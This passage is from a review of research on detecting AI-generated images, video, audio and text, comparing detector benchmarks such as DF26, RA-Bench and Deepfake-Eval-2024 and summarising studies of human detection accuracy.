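The same cropping lowered general-purpose models' scores by 13 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 62% to 34%, because it removed surrounding material they had been using. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a video still of a train because of its Sora watermark, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. In the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, these models' average detection rate fell by 45 points. Where it removed neither, the rate rose by one point. General-purpose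 models therefore work best with the whole post, while visual detectors usually work better if it is cropped first.

### Edits to real photographs

If someone removes one object from a photograph, most of the picture is still genuine. Suppose a detector divides the picture into 200 patches and averages their scores. If the edit covers ten patches that score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.14. Judging by the highest-scoring patch would catch the edit but also cause more false alarms. If each genuine patch had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and errors were independent, about 18% of untouched photographs would be flagged.

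Detection also depends on how an image was edited. *TGIF* (2024) compared edits that paste a generated region into the original photograph with edits that regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged. Traditional forensic tools could find a pasted region but failed on regenerated pictures. Detectors for fully generated images could flag some regenerated pictures but could not show where the edit was.

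Most detectors still fail on images edited by newer models. Jiang and colleagues had six models remove or replace objects in real photographs or fill in part of the picture. Across all these edits, the 17 detectors had average balanced accuracies from 50% to 71%. On edits by FLUX-Fill, which fills in a marked area, 15 of the 17 scored between 45% and 55%. But ForgeLens reached 93% on edits by GPT Image 2, nearly matching its score on images generated entirely by that model. This would make sense if GPT Image 2 redraws the whole picture even when asked for a small change.

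Retraining on fully generated images does not solve the problem of detecting edits. After training on Qwen-Image, LTD's balanced accuracy rose to 93% on fully generated images but reached only 61% on edits. Existing methods also have difficulty locating the edited area. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) tested them on 231,000 images from four editors that follow written instructions, and they did much worse than on older kinds of edits.

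The fairest test is to show a detector both the original picture and the edited one, since to pass it must accept the original and reject the edit. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 such pairs from real circulation. On 17 of the pairs, most systems accepted both pictures as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront, and someone had submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. No system judged both versions of that photograph correctly.

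## How well does software detect AI-generated video?

Detectors trained on older face manipulations do little better than guessing on clips from 2026 video generators, and many detectors designed for generated video do no better. Training on newer clips helps a lot with some generators and hardly at all with others. The best published results exceed 95% accuracy, but they come from tests on video from older generators.

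### From swapped faces to whole scenes

The first deepfake videos were real footage with an altered face. Software either swapped in another person's face or changed the mouth to match new speech. In a fully generated video, a model produces the whole scene.

Face-swap software creates a new face for each frame, aligns it with the head and blends it in. Each pixel of the result is

result = M × new face + (1 − M) × original frame

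where M is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it, and somewhere in between along the edge. The new face usually differs a little from the original frame in sharpness, colour or noise, so a detector can look for a boundary around the face where these properties change. In a fully generated frame, M is in effect 1 everywhere. The same model produced the skin, the hair and the wall behind them, so there is no boundary to find. Detectors of face manipulation also usually crop each frame to the face, which removes any errors in the hands or the background.

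### What video detectors measure

Most video detectors treat a video as a set of pictures, according to *Future-Proofing Deepfake Detection by Integrating Audio, Video, and Text* (Lisena, Lee and colleagues, 2026). These detectors score individual frames and average the results, which can hide a brief fault, just as averaging over a whole picture can hide a small edit.

Temporal detectors look at how the picture changes. One called PwTF-DVD follows each pixel through time and measures how quickly its value fluctuates. Another, D3, measures the "difference of differences", as Hu, Diao and colleagues (2025) explain in *MVAD*. If x is some feature of the picture, D3 in effect computes

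(next x − current x) − (current x − previous x)

D3 measures how much a feature's rate of change varies across video frames. A feature that goes from 10 to 12 to 14 rises by 2 each time, so the difference between the two changes is 0. One that goes from 10 to 12 to 17 rises by 2 and then by 5, so the difference is 3. These differences fluctuate differently in real and generated videos, so D3 can use them to detect generated videos without being trained on fakes.

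Audio-visual detectors check whether the sound fits the picture. *DeepfakeBench-MM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MDS, which turns the sound and the picture into two lists of numbers. It is trained to make the lists similar for real clips and different for fakes. Other detectors combine the two lists and use a classifier to find patterns that distinguish real clips from fakes.

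### Old detectors on new videos

Shykula and colleagues built the DF26 dataset to test whether detectors of face manipulation can recognise fully generated people. It has 271 real clips of one person speaking and 2,420 clips of similar scenes generated by seven models. Every clip is silent, lasts five seconds, and has the same resolution and compression format, so a detector cannot use these features to tell real clips from generated ones.

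The nine detectors in the test were all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The table compares their AUROC on DF26 and on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces.

| Detector | Method | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | temporal | 0.943 | 0.498 |
| PwTF-DVD | temporal | 0.923 | 0.631 |
| GenD-PE | frame-based | 0.899 | 0.697 |
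| GenD-CLIP | frame-based | 0.852 | 0.542 |
| GenD-DINO | frame-based | 0.826 | 0.547 |
| DFD-HR | frame-based | 0.816 | 0.635 |
| FSFM | frame-based | 0.796 | 0.526 |
| Effort | frame-based | 0.787 | 0.440 |
| ForAda | frame-based | 0.756 | 0.566 |

The best detector on Celeb-DF++ was no better than guessing on DF26. Results also varied greatly between generators. PwTF-DVD had an AUROC of 0.929 on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text, but 0.267 on clips from Veo 3.1. Effort scored 0.136 on Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated real clips as more suspicious than generated ones. This may be because the generated clips are cleaner than real footage that has already been compressed for the web.

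To find out how much of the problem came from outdated training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on videos of official statements generated by HunyuanVideo 1.5. DF26 has only 71 real clips of official statements, each paired with one HunyuanVideo clip generated from its first frame. The team then tested the detector on the other kinds of scene, including clips from four commercial generators that it had not trained on.

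| Generator | AUROC before retraining | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.968 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.766 | 0.956 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.710 | 0.699 |

This is a large improvement from so few clips, but it did not extend to Kling, and it depended on which generator was used for training. Retraining on Wan 2.2 instead barely changed the average AUROC over all generators, and retraining on LTX 2.3 lowered it from 0.76 to 0.72. Adding one new generator to the training data therefore may not improve detection of the others.

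DF26 is a hard test of detectors that were not built for generated video. Its clips are too short to show whether a face or room changes over a longer video. They also have no sound, so a detector can't check the voice or whether the lip movements match it.

### People and software miss different clips

Shykula and colleagues also asked volunteers to judge whether clips from DF26 and two collections of manipulated faces were real or fake. The volunteers were mostly students at technical universities, so they may not represent ordinary viewers. They completed 232 sessions, each with 30 silent clips, half of them fake. They correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips from DF26, compared with 74.5% and 75.5% from Celeb-DF++, one of the face collections.

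The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes in DF26 and called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they did better than the paper suggests when it describes 52.6% as near chance. If they had been guessing, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. Their d′ was 0.77 on DF26 and 1.35 on Celeb-DF++. Under the idealised normal curves, a d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as the best detector's 0.697.

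People and detectors often failed on different generators. Volunteers recognised only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame, which is about how often they called real footage fake. Three detectors had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same clips, so the clips must contain traces that people can't see. Volunteers caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's clips, but eight of the nine detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 on them.

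### Detectors trained on generated video

A detector can learn to recognise one video generator almost perfectly and still do poorly on another. Ni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *GenVidBench*, trained the same network on one generator at a time. The network was 97% to nearly 100% accurate on clips from the generator it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 54.7% when it was trained on Pika and tested on Stable Video Diffusion.

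Training on several generators helped. The best detector in the full test, DeMamba, was 85.5% accurate on generators absent from its training data. It caught 34% of the clips from Kling but only one of the 51 from Sora. Its overall AUROC was 0.993, so a lower threshold would have caught many more fakes. But clips from Kling and Sora made up less than 0.5% of the test set, so the AUROC barely reflects performance on them.

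Later detectors improved on these results. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) reported accuracy more than 15% higher than earlier methods on GenVidBench, and *G2VD* (2026) reached 91.9%. But G2VD wrongly flagged about one in five real clips, compared with one in sixteen for the network it was built on. Nearly all the fakes in GenVidBench come from four generators dating from 2022 to 2024, so these scores do not measure how well either detector would handle current AI-generated video.

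*Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that detectors can generalise. Its detector correctly classified 96.3% of fakes and 98.2% of real clips in a test with seven generators absent from its training data. These included Pika 1.5 and Kling 1.5, which are newer than most of GenVidBench's generators but much older than Kling 3.0.

Some tests of video detectors are easier than they sound. *CoCoVideo* (2026) notes that the test sets of two public video benchmarks contain only fakes, so they cannot show how often a detector mistakes real video for fake. Tests on "unseen" video can also include generators the detector was trained on. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) trains its detector on clips from ten generators, including Gen-3 and Kling 1.0, and its held-out collections contain more clips from those two as well as clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

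### Skyra and the five-second clue

Skyra, a multimodal model, examines 16 frames of a video and names any fault, with its time and position, before answering "real" or "fake". In *Skyra*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on faults that people had marked, such as objects that vanish or move unnaturally. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, with an extra penalty for calling a real video fake. Without that penalty, Skyra caught 99% of fakes, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 76% because it labelled so many real videos fake.

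The table shows how the final version performed on three collections. ViF-Bench is Li and colleagues' own test set, with about 3,000 clips from generators including Sora 2. GenVideo contains older generators. RA-Bench, from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), has 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, and 16,056 fakes from nine recent generators. Some of the false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rate.

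| Test | Fakes caught | Real clips wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViF-Bench | 88% | 6% | 91% |
| ViF-Bench, after JPEG compression | 89% | 27% | 81% |
| GenVideo | 46% | 2% | 72% |
| RA-Bench | 55% | 16% | 70% |
| RA-Bench, without timestamps | 61% | 51% | 55% |

Compression hardly changed the share of fakes Skyra caught, but it roughly quadrupled the false alarms. Even on uncompressed clips, only about 12% of Skyra's alarms would be correct if one clip in a hundred were generated. The weak GenVideo result was easier to fix, as Skyra caught 88% of the fakes after further training on 2,200 clips from that collection.

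The last row of the table casts doubt on Skyra's other results. Skyra receives the time of each frame along with the picture, and Liang and colleagues noticed that it was much more likely to call clips fake if they ended at exactly five seconds. They used Wan 2.2 to generate two sets of videos from the same prompts and images. Skyra caught 38% of the fakes in the set with varied lengths, and 98% in the set where every video lasted about five seconds.

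Videos of different lengths could also look different, so Liang and colleagues gave Skyra the same frames but replaced the times with numbers. Skyra's preference for five-second clips almost disappeared, and its balanced accuracy on RA-Bench fell to 55%. In the data released with Skyra, clips that end at exactly five seconds are also more likely to be labelled "fake". Skyra's 91% on ViF-Bench may therefore partly reflect clip length, even though its explanations refer to visible faults.

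### Other detectors on recent generators

Liang and colleagues also tested seven conventional detectors, three of them designed for generated video. In earlier tests, these detectors had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99. On RA-Bench, their average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.57 for every generator. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, they caught on average 3% to 8% of the fakes, depending on the generator, while flagging clips at random would catch 5%. Training on swapped faces can't fully explain this failure, as it might the DF26 result.

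General-purpose models did somewhat better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 63%, ranging from 54% on Seedance 2.0 to 75% on LTX. GPT-5.5 accepted over 99% of the real clips but caught less than 5% of the fakes. When asked for a score instead of a verdict, it had an AUROC of 0.62, so its scores contained some information that its yes-or-no answers did not. Both models predate the current generation, and newer ones may do better.

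Gemini's detection seems to depend partly on the same faults that people notice. Liang and colleagues collected 633 generated clips that all five human reviewers had judged real. Gemini detected 34% of these, compared with 50% of all clips from the same mix of generators. The conventional detectors did almost equally badly on both groups.

### Real starting frames and reposted clips

Every fake in RA-Bench starts from a frame of real footage. Someone could use the same method to turn a news photograph into a false video of what happened next. To see how much the real frame matters, Liang and colleagues used Wan 2.2 to generate clips with and without real frames. Averaged across five set-ups, Skyra and BusterX++, another multimodal detector, caught 71% of the clips made from text alone, 43% of those made from a real first frame, and 28% of those made from real first and last frames.

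The conventional detectors did not follow this pattern. Their average AUROC was 0.33 on clips made from text alone, because they tended to rate those clips as less suspicious than real footage. On clips with a real first frame, that error disappeared, but the average rose only to 0.51, about the same as guessing.

Sharing a video can remove much of the remaining evidence. Liang and colleagues simulated this by compressing the clips again, halving their width and height, cutting them to eight frames per second and adding a news badge. They treated real and fake clips alike. The average share of fakes caught by the Skyra and BusterX++ set-ups fell from 46% to 1.4%. Compression alone reduced the detection rate to 30%, and adding the badge reduced it to 14%, although the scene had not changed. This combination was harsh, and a platform that keeps the original resolution and frame rate would preserve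 more evidence for detectors.

### Does motion help?

Video contains evidence that a single picture doesn't, but current detectors make little use of it. The two temporal detectors beat all seven frame-based ones on Celeb-DF++, but the frame-based GenD-PE came first on DF26. PwTF-DVD, a temporal detector, was still the best of the nine on clips made from a real first frame.

The RA-Bench results are similar. The four detectors that analyze single frames averaged an AUROC of 0.50 across the nine generators, and the three that use several frames together averaged 0.54. The best detector in each group scored 0.61.

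One possible explanation is that detectors sample too few frames and miss brief faults. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving five detectors a different selection of eight frames, with four spread across the clip and four in a row at the moment of greatest change. The average AUROC rose by only 0.01. The detectors may fail to recognize the faults in these frames because they were trained on video from older generators, which had different faults.

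Motion seems to help general-purpose models detect AI-generated video. Gemini was about 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to find signs of generation in clips with a lot of movement than in nearly still ones, after adjusting for the generator and the original scene. A moving scene gives a generator more chances to make mistakes that a model with some knowledge of the world can detect.

### Does sound help?

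DF26 and RA-Bench contain no sound, but many current generators produce it along with the picture. *OmniVChat* (2026) lists Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and Wan 3.0 among them. When a video has sound, a viewer or detector can check the soundtrack and how well it fits the picture.

Detectors that analyse both face and voice work well on familiar data but less well on other data. Zhao and colleagues trained nine audio-visual detectors on a collection of 1.1 million fakes and tested two general-purpose models without training them. The best detector, FRADE, had an AUROC of 0.994 on that collection but between 0.507 and 0.868 on four others. In some audio-visual datasets, the fakes accidentally begin with a brief silence, so Zhao and colleagues cut the first 80 milliseconds from every clip to prevent detectors from using it as a clue.

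Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of scenes and sounds. In one test, they added generated sound to real videos. Three audio-visual detectors, trained on sound from one generator, averaged 47%, 61% and 76% accuracy on sound from three other generators. The detector that averaged 61% caught 99% of the fakes but also flagged about three-quarters of the genuine clips. In another test, generated people spoke with genuine recorded voices. The same three detectors were 48% to 50% accurate, while D3, which ignores sound, was 54% accurate.

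Checking whether speech matches lip movements is also likely to become less useful. Lisena and colleagues point out that newer fakes match the two closely, so a detector that looks mainly for mismatches will find fewer of them. A model that generates the voice and face together could produce a fully synthetic clip in which the two match perfectly.

Sound can still reveal other faults. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models on close-up videos of activities such as cutting and tapping, where the sound has to match both the material and the movement. Including the sound improved detection, but the best model was 71% accurate, compared with 87.5% for ten human judges. Removing visible watermarks lowered the models' performance by about 30 percentage points on average.

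Judging the sound and picture separately may work better for videos of people speaking. Zhao and colleagues compared a detector that combines sound and picture internally with a simpler system that averages the scores of an audio detector and a video detector. On two of four unfamiliar collections of videos, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.79 and from 0.51 to 0.68. Averaging did worse on the other two, where the fakes change only a small part of a real recording.

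A platform could use one of the strong commercial speech detectors for the audio score. The detector would not catch a generated face speaking with a real voice, and its results on ordinary voice clones may not apply to voices made by Veo or Kling.

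## Do the differences remain when the tests are comparable, and what explains them?

In tests of one medium at a time, detection software does best on text that AI wrote from scratch and worst on fully generated video. In tests that cover several media, the order changes with the measure, the year and the detector. Differences in training data explain much of this. The clearest lasting difference is that copying a text loses no evidence of whether AI made it, while sharing a recording or picture usually destroys some.

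### Real fakes from 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on audio, images and video that circulated in 2024. Social media users had flagged the items as suspicious, or people had submitted them to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The team tested three open-source detectors per medium, retrained them on 60% of the collection, and also tested the December 2024 versions of 22 commercial models.

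| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open detectors on their original tests, average AUROC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Open detectors on this collection | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Open detectors after retraining | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Best commercial detector, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Best commercial detector, accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82% |
| Fakes it caught | 77% | 84% | 71% |
| Genuine items it flagged (calculated) | about 21% | about 7% | about 1% |

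Chandra and colleagues report that the open detectors' AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. However, the scores in their table give a fall of 41% for video, which would make it the smallest of the three. Neither set of figures is good evidence about how the media differ, because all three groups of detectors ended up close to guessing, and a detector that drops from its original score to pure guessing loses 46% to 50% of its AUROC.

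The commercial results are more informative, but the ranking of audio, images and video depends on the measure. Audio ranks first by accuracy and AUROC. Images rank first on false alarms, because the best image detector flagged very few genuine pictures, but it also missed a larger share of fakes than the best audio and video detectors. Video ranks last on every measure except the share of fakes caught.

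Retraining raised the average AUROC by 0.39 for audio, 0.15 for video and only 0.08 for images. The weak image result came largely from how the original team retrained its detectors. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports much better results from the same training images. One of the three original image detectors put a simple classifier on top of a large pretrained network, and was 63% accurate after retraining. Castaneda and colleagues used the same general approach but adjusted the whole network, with a better-chosen learning rate, and reached 81% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.89, almost level with the best commercial detector.

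### Why this collection cannot rank the media

The audio labels favour commercial detectors. When analysts could not tell from a recording's source whether a voice was synthetic or a skilled impression, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Some fakes that commercial detectors missed may therefore have been left out of the test. Chandra and colleagues think this probably explains why commercial detectors did so well on audio. It can't be the only reason good speech detectors score well, because many systems also did well in the later Podonos test, whose labels did not depend on detectors.

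Audio detectors also had far more training examples than image detectors. The team cut the recordings into four-second pieces, and a tenth of the audio test set came to 2,000 pieces, so the training set must have had about 30,000, compared with 1,161 training images. Pieces of the same recording resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller than the difference in counts, but it is probably still large.

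The way people chose the items may also hide differences between media. Users often submitted an item because they could not tell whether it was real, so obvious fakes are probably rare in all three groups. The team removed pictures and videos without realistic faces, so the results do not apply to fake receipts or landscapes.

Text is missing altogether, and it would be hard to check in the same way. The analysts often checked an item by finding the original photograph or full-length video, but an AI-written post usually has no original to find.

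### Tests with text or newer generators

*LOKI* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) did include text. It tested general-purpose AI models on about 18,000 questions covering video, images, audio, text and 3D objects, and compared their answers with those of people and of one specialised detector for each medium except 3D objects. The table shows accuracy in judging whether a single item was real or synthetic, where guessing would give about 50%.

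| | People | Specialised detector | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 83.5% | 53.1% | 71.3% |
| Images | 80.1% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Audio | 69.2% | 69.4% | 51.2% |
| Text | 68.5% | 72.1% | 61.5% |

The order of difficulty across media for the specialised detectors was exactly the reverse of the order for people. But there was only one detector per medium, so a different choice of detectors could easily change their order. The audio detector, AASIST, also had an advantage because LOKI took its speech clips from ASVspoof 2019, a dataset on which AASIST does extremely well.

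The results for general-purpose models are out of date. In LOKI, GPT-4o was the best of them on video and images but only 56% accurate on text. It did about as badly in the 2026 test by Desai and colleagues, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time, so the improvement came from better models rather than an easier test. In two years, text went from one of these models' weakest media to probably their strongest. Accuracy on video has not improved as much so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 63% on RA-Bench, although the clips in that test were much harder than LOKI's.

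*Omni-Fake* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to detect synthetic images, audio, general video and "talking heads" (clips of a person speaking, with sound). It compared separate detectors for each medium with a single detector trained on one medium after another, with some earlier material repeated at each stage, followed by a round of reinforcement learning.

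| | Items in the main dataset | Accuracy, separate detectors | Accuracy, single detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 790,000 | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| General video | 210,000 | 76.8% | 89.8% |
| Audio | 120,000 | 79.7% | 92.1% |
| Talking heads | 15,000 | 89.7% | 96.2% |

Better training raised accuracy on audio by 12 percentage points and reduced the gap between the best and worst of the first three media from 7 points to about 2, so the training method mattered more than the medium. Accuracy was highest on talking heads even though they had the least data, but that task was also easier because the detector only had to distinguish real items from synthetic ones. For the other media, it also had to recognise partly manipulated items.

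These scores are for items like those in the training data. Li and colleagues also built a test from generators that the detectors had not seen, and accuracy fell in every medium. People found the new videos easy (91% accuracy), the images harder (72%) and the audio very hard (58%), the same order as in LOKI.

Omni-Fake has no text, and neither does *MOZAIC* (2026), a newer benchmark for audio and video.

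### The same software is not the same test

DetectZoo, a toolkit by Ebrahimi and colleagues, lets researchers run 61 detectors (36 for text, 15 for images and 10 for audio) through one program. It also loads 22 datasets and calculates measures such as AUROC and the equal error rate in the same way for all three media. This removes a common source of confusion, because papers often process files or calculate scores differently. DetectZoo does not cover video.

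DetectZoo's scores do not show in which medium detection is easiest, because each detector runs on datasets for its own medium, and those differ in difficulty. The main experiments check whether the toolkit reproduces published results, so they use the same test data as the original papers. An average over the text datasets would mostly reflect how much polished or rewritten text they contain. AEROBLADE, an image detector, scored close to chance on several collections of GAN images but was up to 97% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A researcher could make either text or images look easier to detect by choosing different datasets.

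Pagon and colleagues asked whether high benchmark scores show that detectors have learned anything specific to fakes. They extended their speech test method to video and images, again training only a simple classifier on the features of a general-purpose network. On video, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. On frames from face videos, which served as the image test, the figures were 0.797 and 0.830. On the speech benchmark ASVspoof 2019, the classifier's equal error rate was 4.8%, compared with 4.0% for the best single system from the original challenge.

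The audit concludes that such benchmarks mostly reward a general understanding of the medium and are unlikely to represent realistic threats. The results support the first claim well, but they do not establish the second on their own, because a general network could pick up real traces of generation that also appear in fakes outside the benchmark. The results do show that much of the complexity in specialised detectors adds little on these tests.

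In video and face images, as in speech, the classifier tended to miss generators whose output was closer to real items than to familiar fakes. Pagon and colleagues measured how far each new generator's output lay from real items and from the fakes in the training data. If there were only one feature, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each group, the distance between two groups would be

distance = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

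Suppose real speech has a mean of 0 on this feature, the old fakes have a mean of 5, and every group has the same spread, so the distance between two groups is the squared difference between their means. A new generator with a mean of 4 is at a distance of 16 from real speech and 1 from the old fakes, so a detector trained on the old fakes should catch its output. If the generator's mean is 1 instead, it is at a distance of 1 from real speech and 16 from the old fakes, and the detector will probably miss its output.

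The difference between the two distances correlated with detection success at up to 0.74 for video, 0.63 for face images and 0.70 for speech. These are the highest values from any network layer the team tried, so they somewhat overstate the relationship. Even so, resemblance to familiar fakes seems to matter in all three media. It can also make a large difference within one medium, as the simple classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across video generators.

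### Keeping detectors up to date

If unfamiliar generators cause most failures, regular retraining should help. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes BitMind's paid competition between makers of fakes and makers of detectors, which is meant to provide that retraining. Makers of fakes earn more if their fakes fool the current detectors. The system updates the test material about every four hours, and BitMind periodically refines the winning detector and releases a dated version.

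The competition scores detectors with

score = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3)

where M measures how well the verdicts match the truth and B measures the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Both are scaled so that higher is better. A detector with an M of 0.9 but a B of 0.5 scores 0.63, while one with 0.8 on both scores 0.8. This discourages detectors that usually give the right verdict but are wildly overconfident when they are wrong.

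BitMind's own results show how the order of two media can change from test to test:

| Test | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, AUROC | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, fakes caught at 1% false positives | 58% | 24% |
| Recent generators, November 2025 version, AUROC | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| Recent generators, April 2026 version, AUROC | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Fakes made in June and July 2026, share caught | 92% | 80% |

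BitMind trained the April version, but not the November one, on other output from the recent generators. It also changed the design between versions, so newer data may not explain the whole improvement. The gain was similar for images (0.06) and video (0.07), so neither medium seems to have changed much faster than the other over those five months, at least for this detector.

The April version still had trouble with the 2024 videos, even though it was more than a year newer, so outdated training does not fully explain why that collection was difficult. The recent test set includes output from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, whereas the 2024 collection contains many partly altered videos. BitMind's detector looks at only about 16 frames of a video, so it could miss a brief alteration.

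The last row of the table is the best check on how long a detector stays useful, because all the fakes were made more than two months after BitMind finished the April version. Detection rates were stable over the three weeks of the test. But the test included no genuine media, so it does not show how often the detectors would have flagged similar real material as fake.

### More data per item does not make detection easier

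The amount of data a detector can examine does not by itself explain the differences between media. A 500-word message has about 690 tokens, and a five-second voice clip has 80,000 measurements. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million pixels, and ten seconds of video at the average resolution and frame rate of the 2024 collection has about 124 million. If the amount of data determined how easy detection was, video would be the easiest medium for software and text the hardest, but the results of the best detectors are nearly the opposite.

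Much of the data in a video is repetitive, since each frame looks much like the next. Detectors also discard most of the data. Sixteen frames at BitMind's input size contain about 2% as many pixels as the ten-second clip. Using more frames might help, but Liang and colleagues found that choosing frames more carefully barely improved the detectors they tested.

The difference between synthetic and genuine items matters more than the amount of data in each, as the total variation bound for text shows. A few hundred word choices can be enough to identify generated text, while millions of pixels may contain no difference that a detector has learned to recognise. Even within a medium, length helps only if the extra material contains new evidence, and a longer shot of a still room may add almost none.

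### Are detectors checking for signs of a real recording?

Recordings have physical regularities that text lacks. A camera sensor adds its own noise, shadows depend on the light, and the sound of a voice depends on the speaker's throat and mouth and on the room. A generator has to imitate all of this, so in principle a detector could look for missing or inconsistent regularities. This should make audio, images and video easier to check than text.

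A detector's success often depends on whether it has trained on similar fakes. This suggests that current detectors don't rely very much on signs of a real camera or microphone. If they mainly checked for those signs, a new generator would cause them little trouble, because its output would lack them too.

BitMind's image results suggest that detectors may instead rely partly on the traces that many generators leave when they enlarge a compressed picture. Its detector had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 generators but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which creates pixels directly. The evidence is mixed, because the detector also did well on two GANs and on Imagen 3, which BitMind does not count among the generators that enlarge compressed pictures. Physical regularities may therefore be more useful to future detectors than to current ones.

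### Copying preserves text but damages recordings

Copying and pasting a message, or retyping it carefully, preserves every word, so a text detector gives the copy the same score as the original. Sharing an image, voice message or video usually compresses it, and taking a screenshot or re-recording it from a loudspeaker changes it further. The media differ in this way because text consists of discrete symbols, while the traces of AI generation in recordings are often slight variations in sound or colour.

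How much detection suffers depends on the detector and on how people share the file. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real political deepfakes and found that simple manipulations weakened all of them, especially on video. Training detectors on compressed examples helps, but it cannot restore detail that compression has removed.

Text is especially vulnerable to rewriting. A person can change most of the words and keep the message, whereas few people could redraw a photograph or re-record a voice and keep what made it convincing. Rewriting takes more effort than forwarding a file, though, unless a model does it. The advantage of text is therefore greatest when people pass on a message unchanged.

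### Old training data explains many failures

Image and video detectors have both made large gains without any change in the medium. Chandra and colleagues found that two open video detectors were on average 21 percentage points less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. After the detectors were retrained on a collection that included such videos, the gap shrank to 5 points. In the DF26 experiment, Shykula and colleagues found similar improvements on videos from several newer generators, but not all.

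Even after retraining, the detectors were 35 points less accurate on videos altered outside the face, such as those with a changed object or location, than on other videos. The gap was smaller before retraining. Chandra and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the detectors, most of which assume that any manipulation affects a face and lasts for the whole video. A detector designed for whole scenes might do better, so this too is a weakness of current software more than of video as a medium.

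Frequent new releases make a detector less accurate only if they change the features it relies on. Companies often release new language models too, yet the best text detectors still recognise ordinary output from the latest ones. But these detectors are updated regularly, so their success does not show how well an old text detector would work on new models. A fair comparison would stop updating one good detector per medium on the same date, then test them all on new generators every few months. BitMind has done something close to this for images and video, but not for audio or text.

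### Research effort

Researchers may also have put more work into some media than others. In the DetectZoo toolkit, text has 36 of the 61 detectors and 11 of the 22 datasets, while audio has 10 detectors and 4 datasets. These counts partly reflect choices about what to include, so they are a poor measure of total effort. Many of the text detectors are variations on the same idea and fail on the same rewritten texts, so having many methods does not guarantee reliable detection.

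Developers' work on a realistic shared test seems to matter more. In the Podonos speech test, the number of highly accurate systems rose from two to thirteen in five months. Some of that rise may come from new entrants or from tuning systems to the kinds of clips in the test. But such a large, fast change means that a medium's current scores can depend more on how much work developers have done than on how detectable its fakes are.

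## In which media can people still tell the difference?

Most people do only somewhat better than guessing on current synthetic content, and no medium is consistently the easiest for them. In reviews that pool many studies, people are most accurate on audio and least accurate on text, but in some direct comparisons they are most accurate on video and among their least accurate on audio. The generator, the subject and the person judging usually matter more than the medium. Some of the best human results come from people who use language models a lot and were judging text.

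### Two reviews

Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |

All four intervals include 50%, and they overlap heavily. Audio leads text by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. A gap of 10 points or more would appear nearly half the time even if people were equally good at both. The media could still differ, since eight audio results are too few to reliably detect a 10-point difference.

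Diel and colleagues also report that participants had a 39% chance of detecting a fake, although their overall accuracy was 56%. Both figures can be right if people mostly answer "real", because they then miss many fakes but get most genuine items right.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Accuracy was clearly above chance in all three estimates for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. This looks like a ranking, but it depends heavily on how many people took part in each study. Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of participants, however many items each of them judged. By that method, a study with n participants counts as above chance only if their average accuracy exceeds about

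50% + 98%/√n

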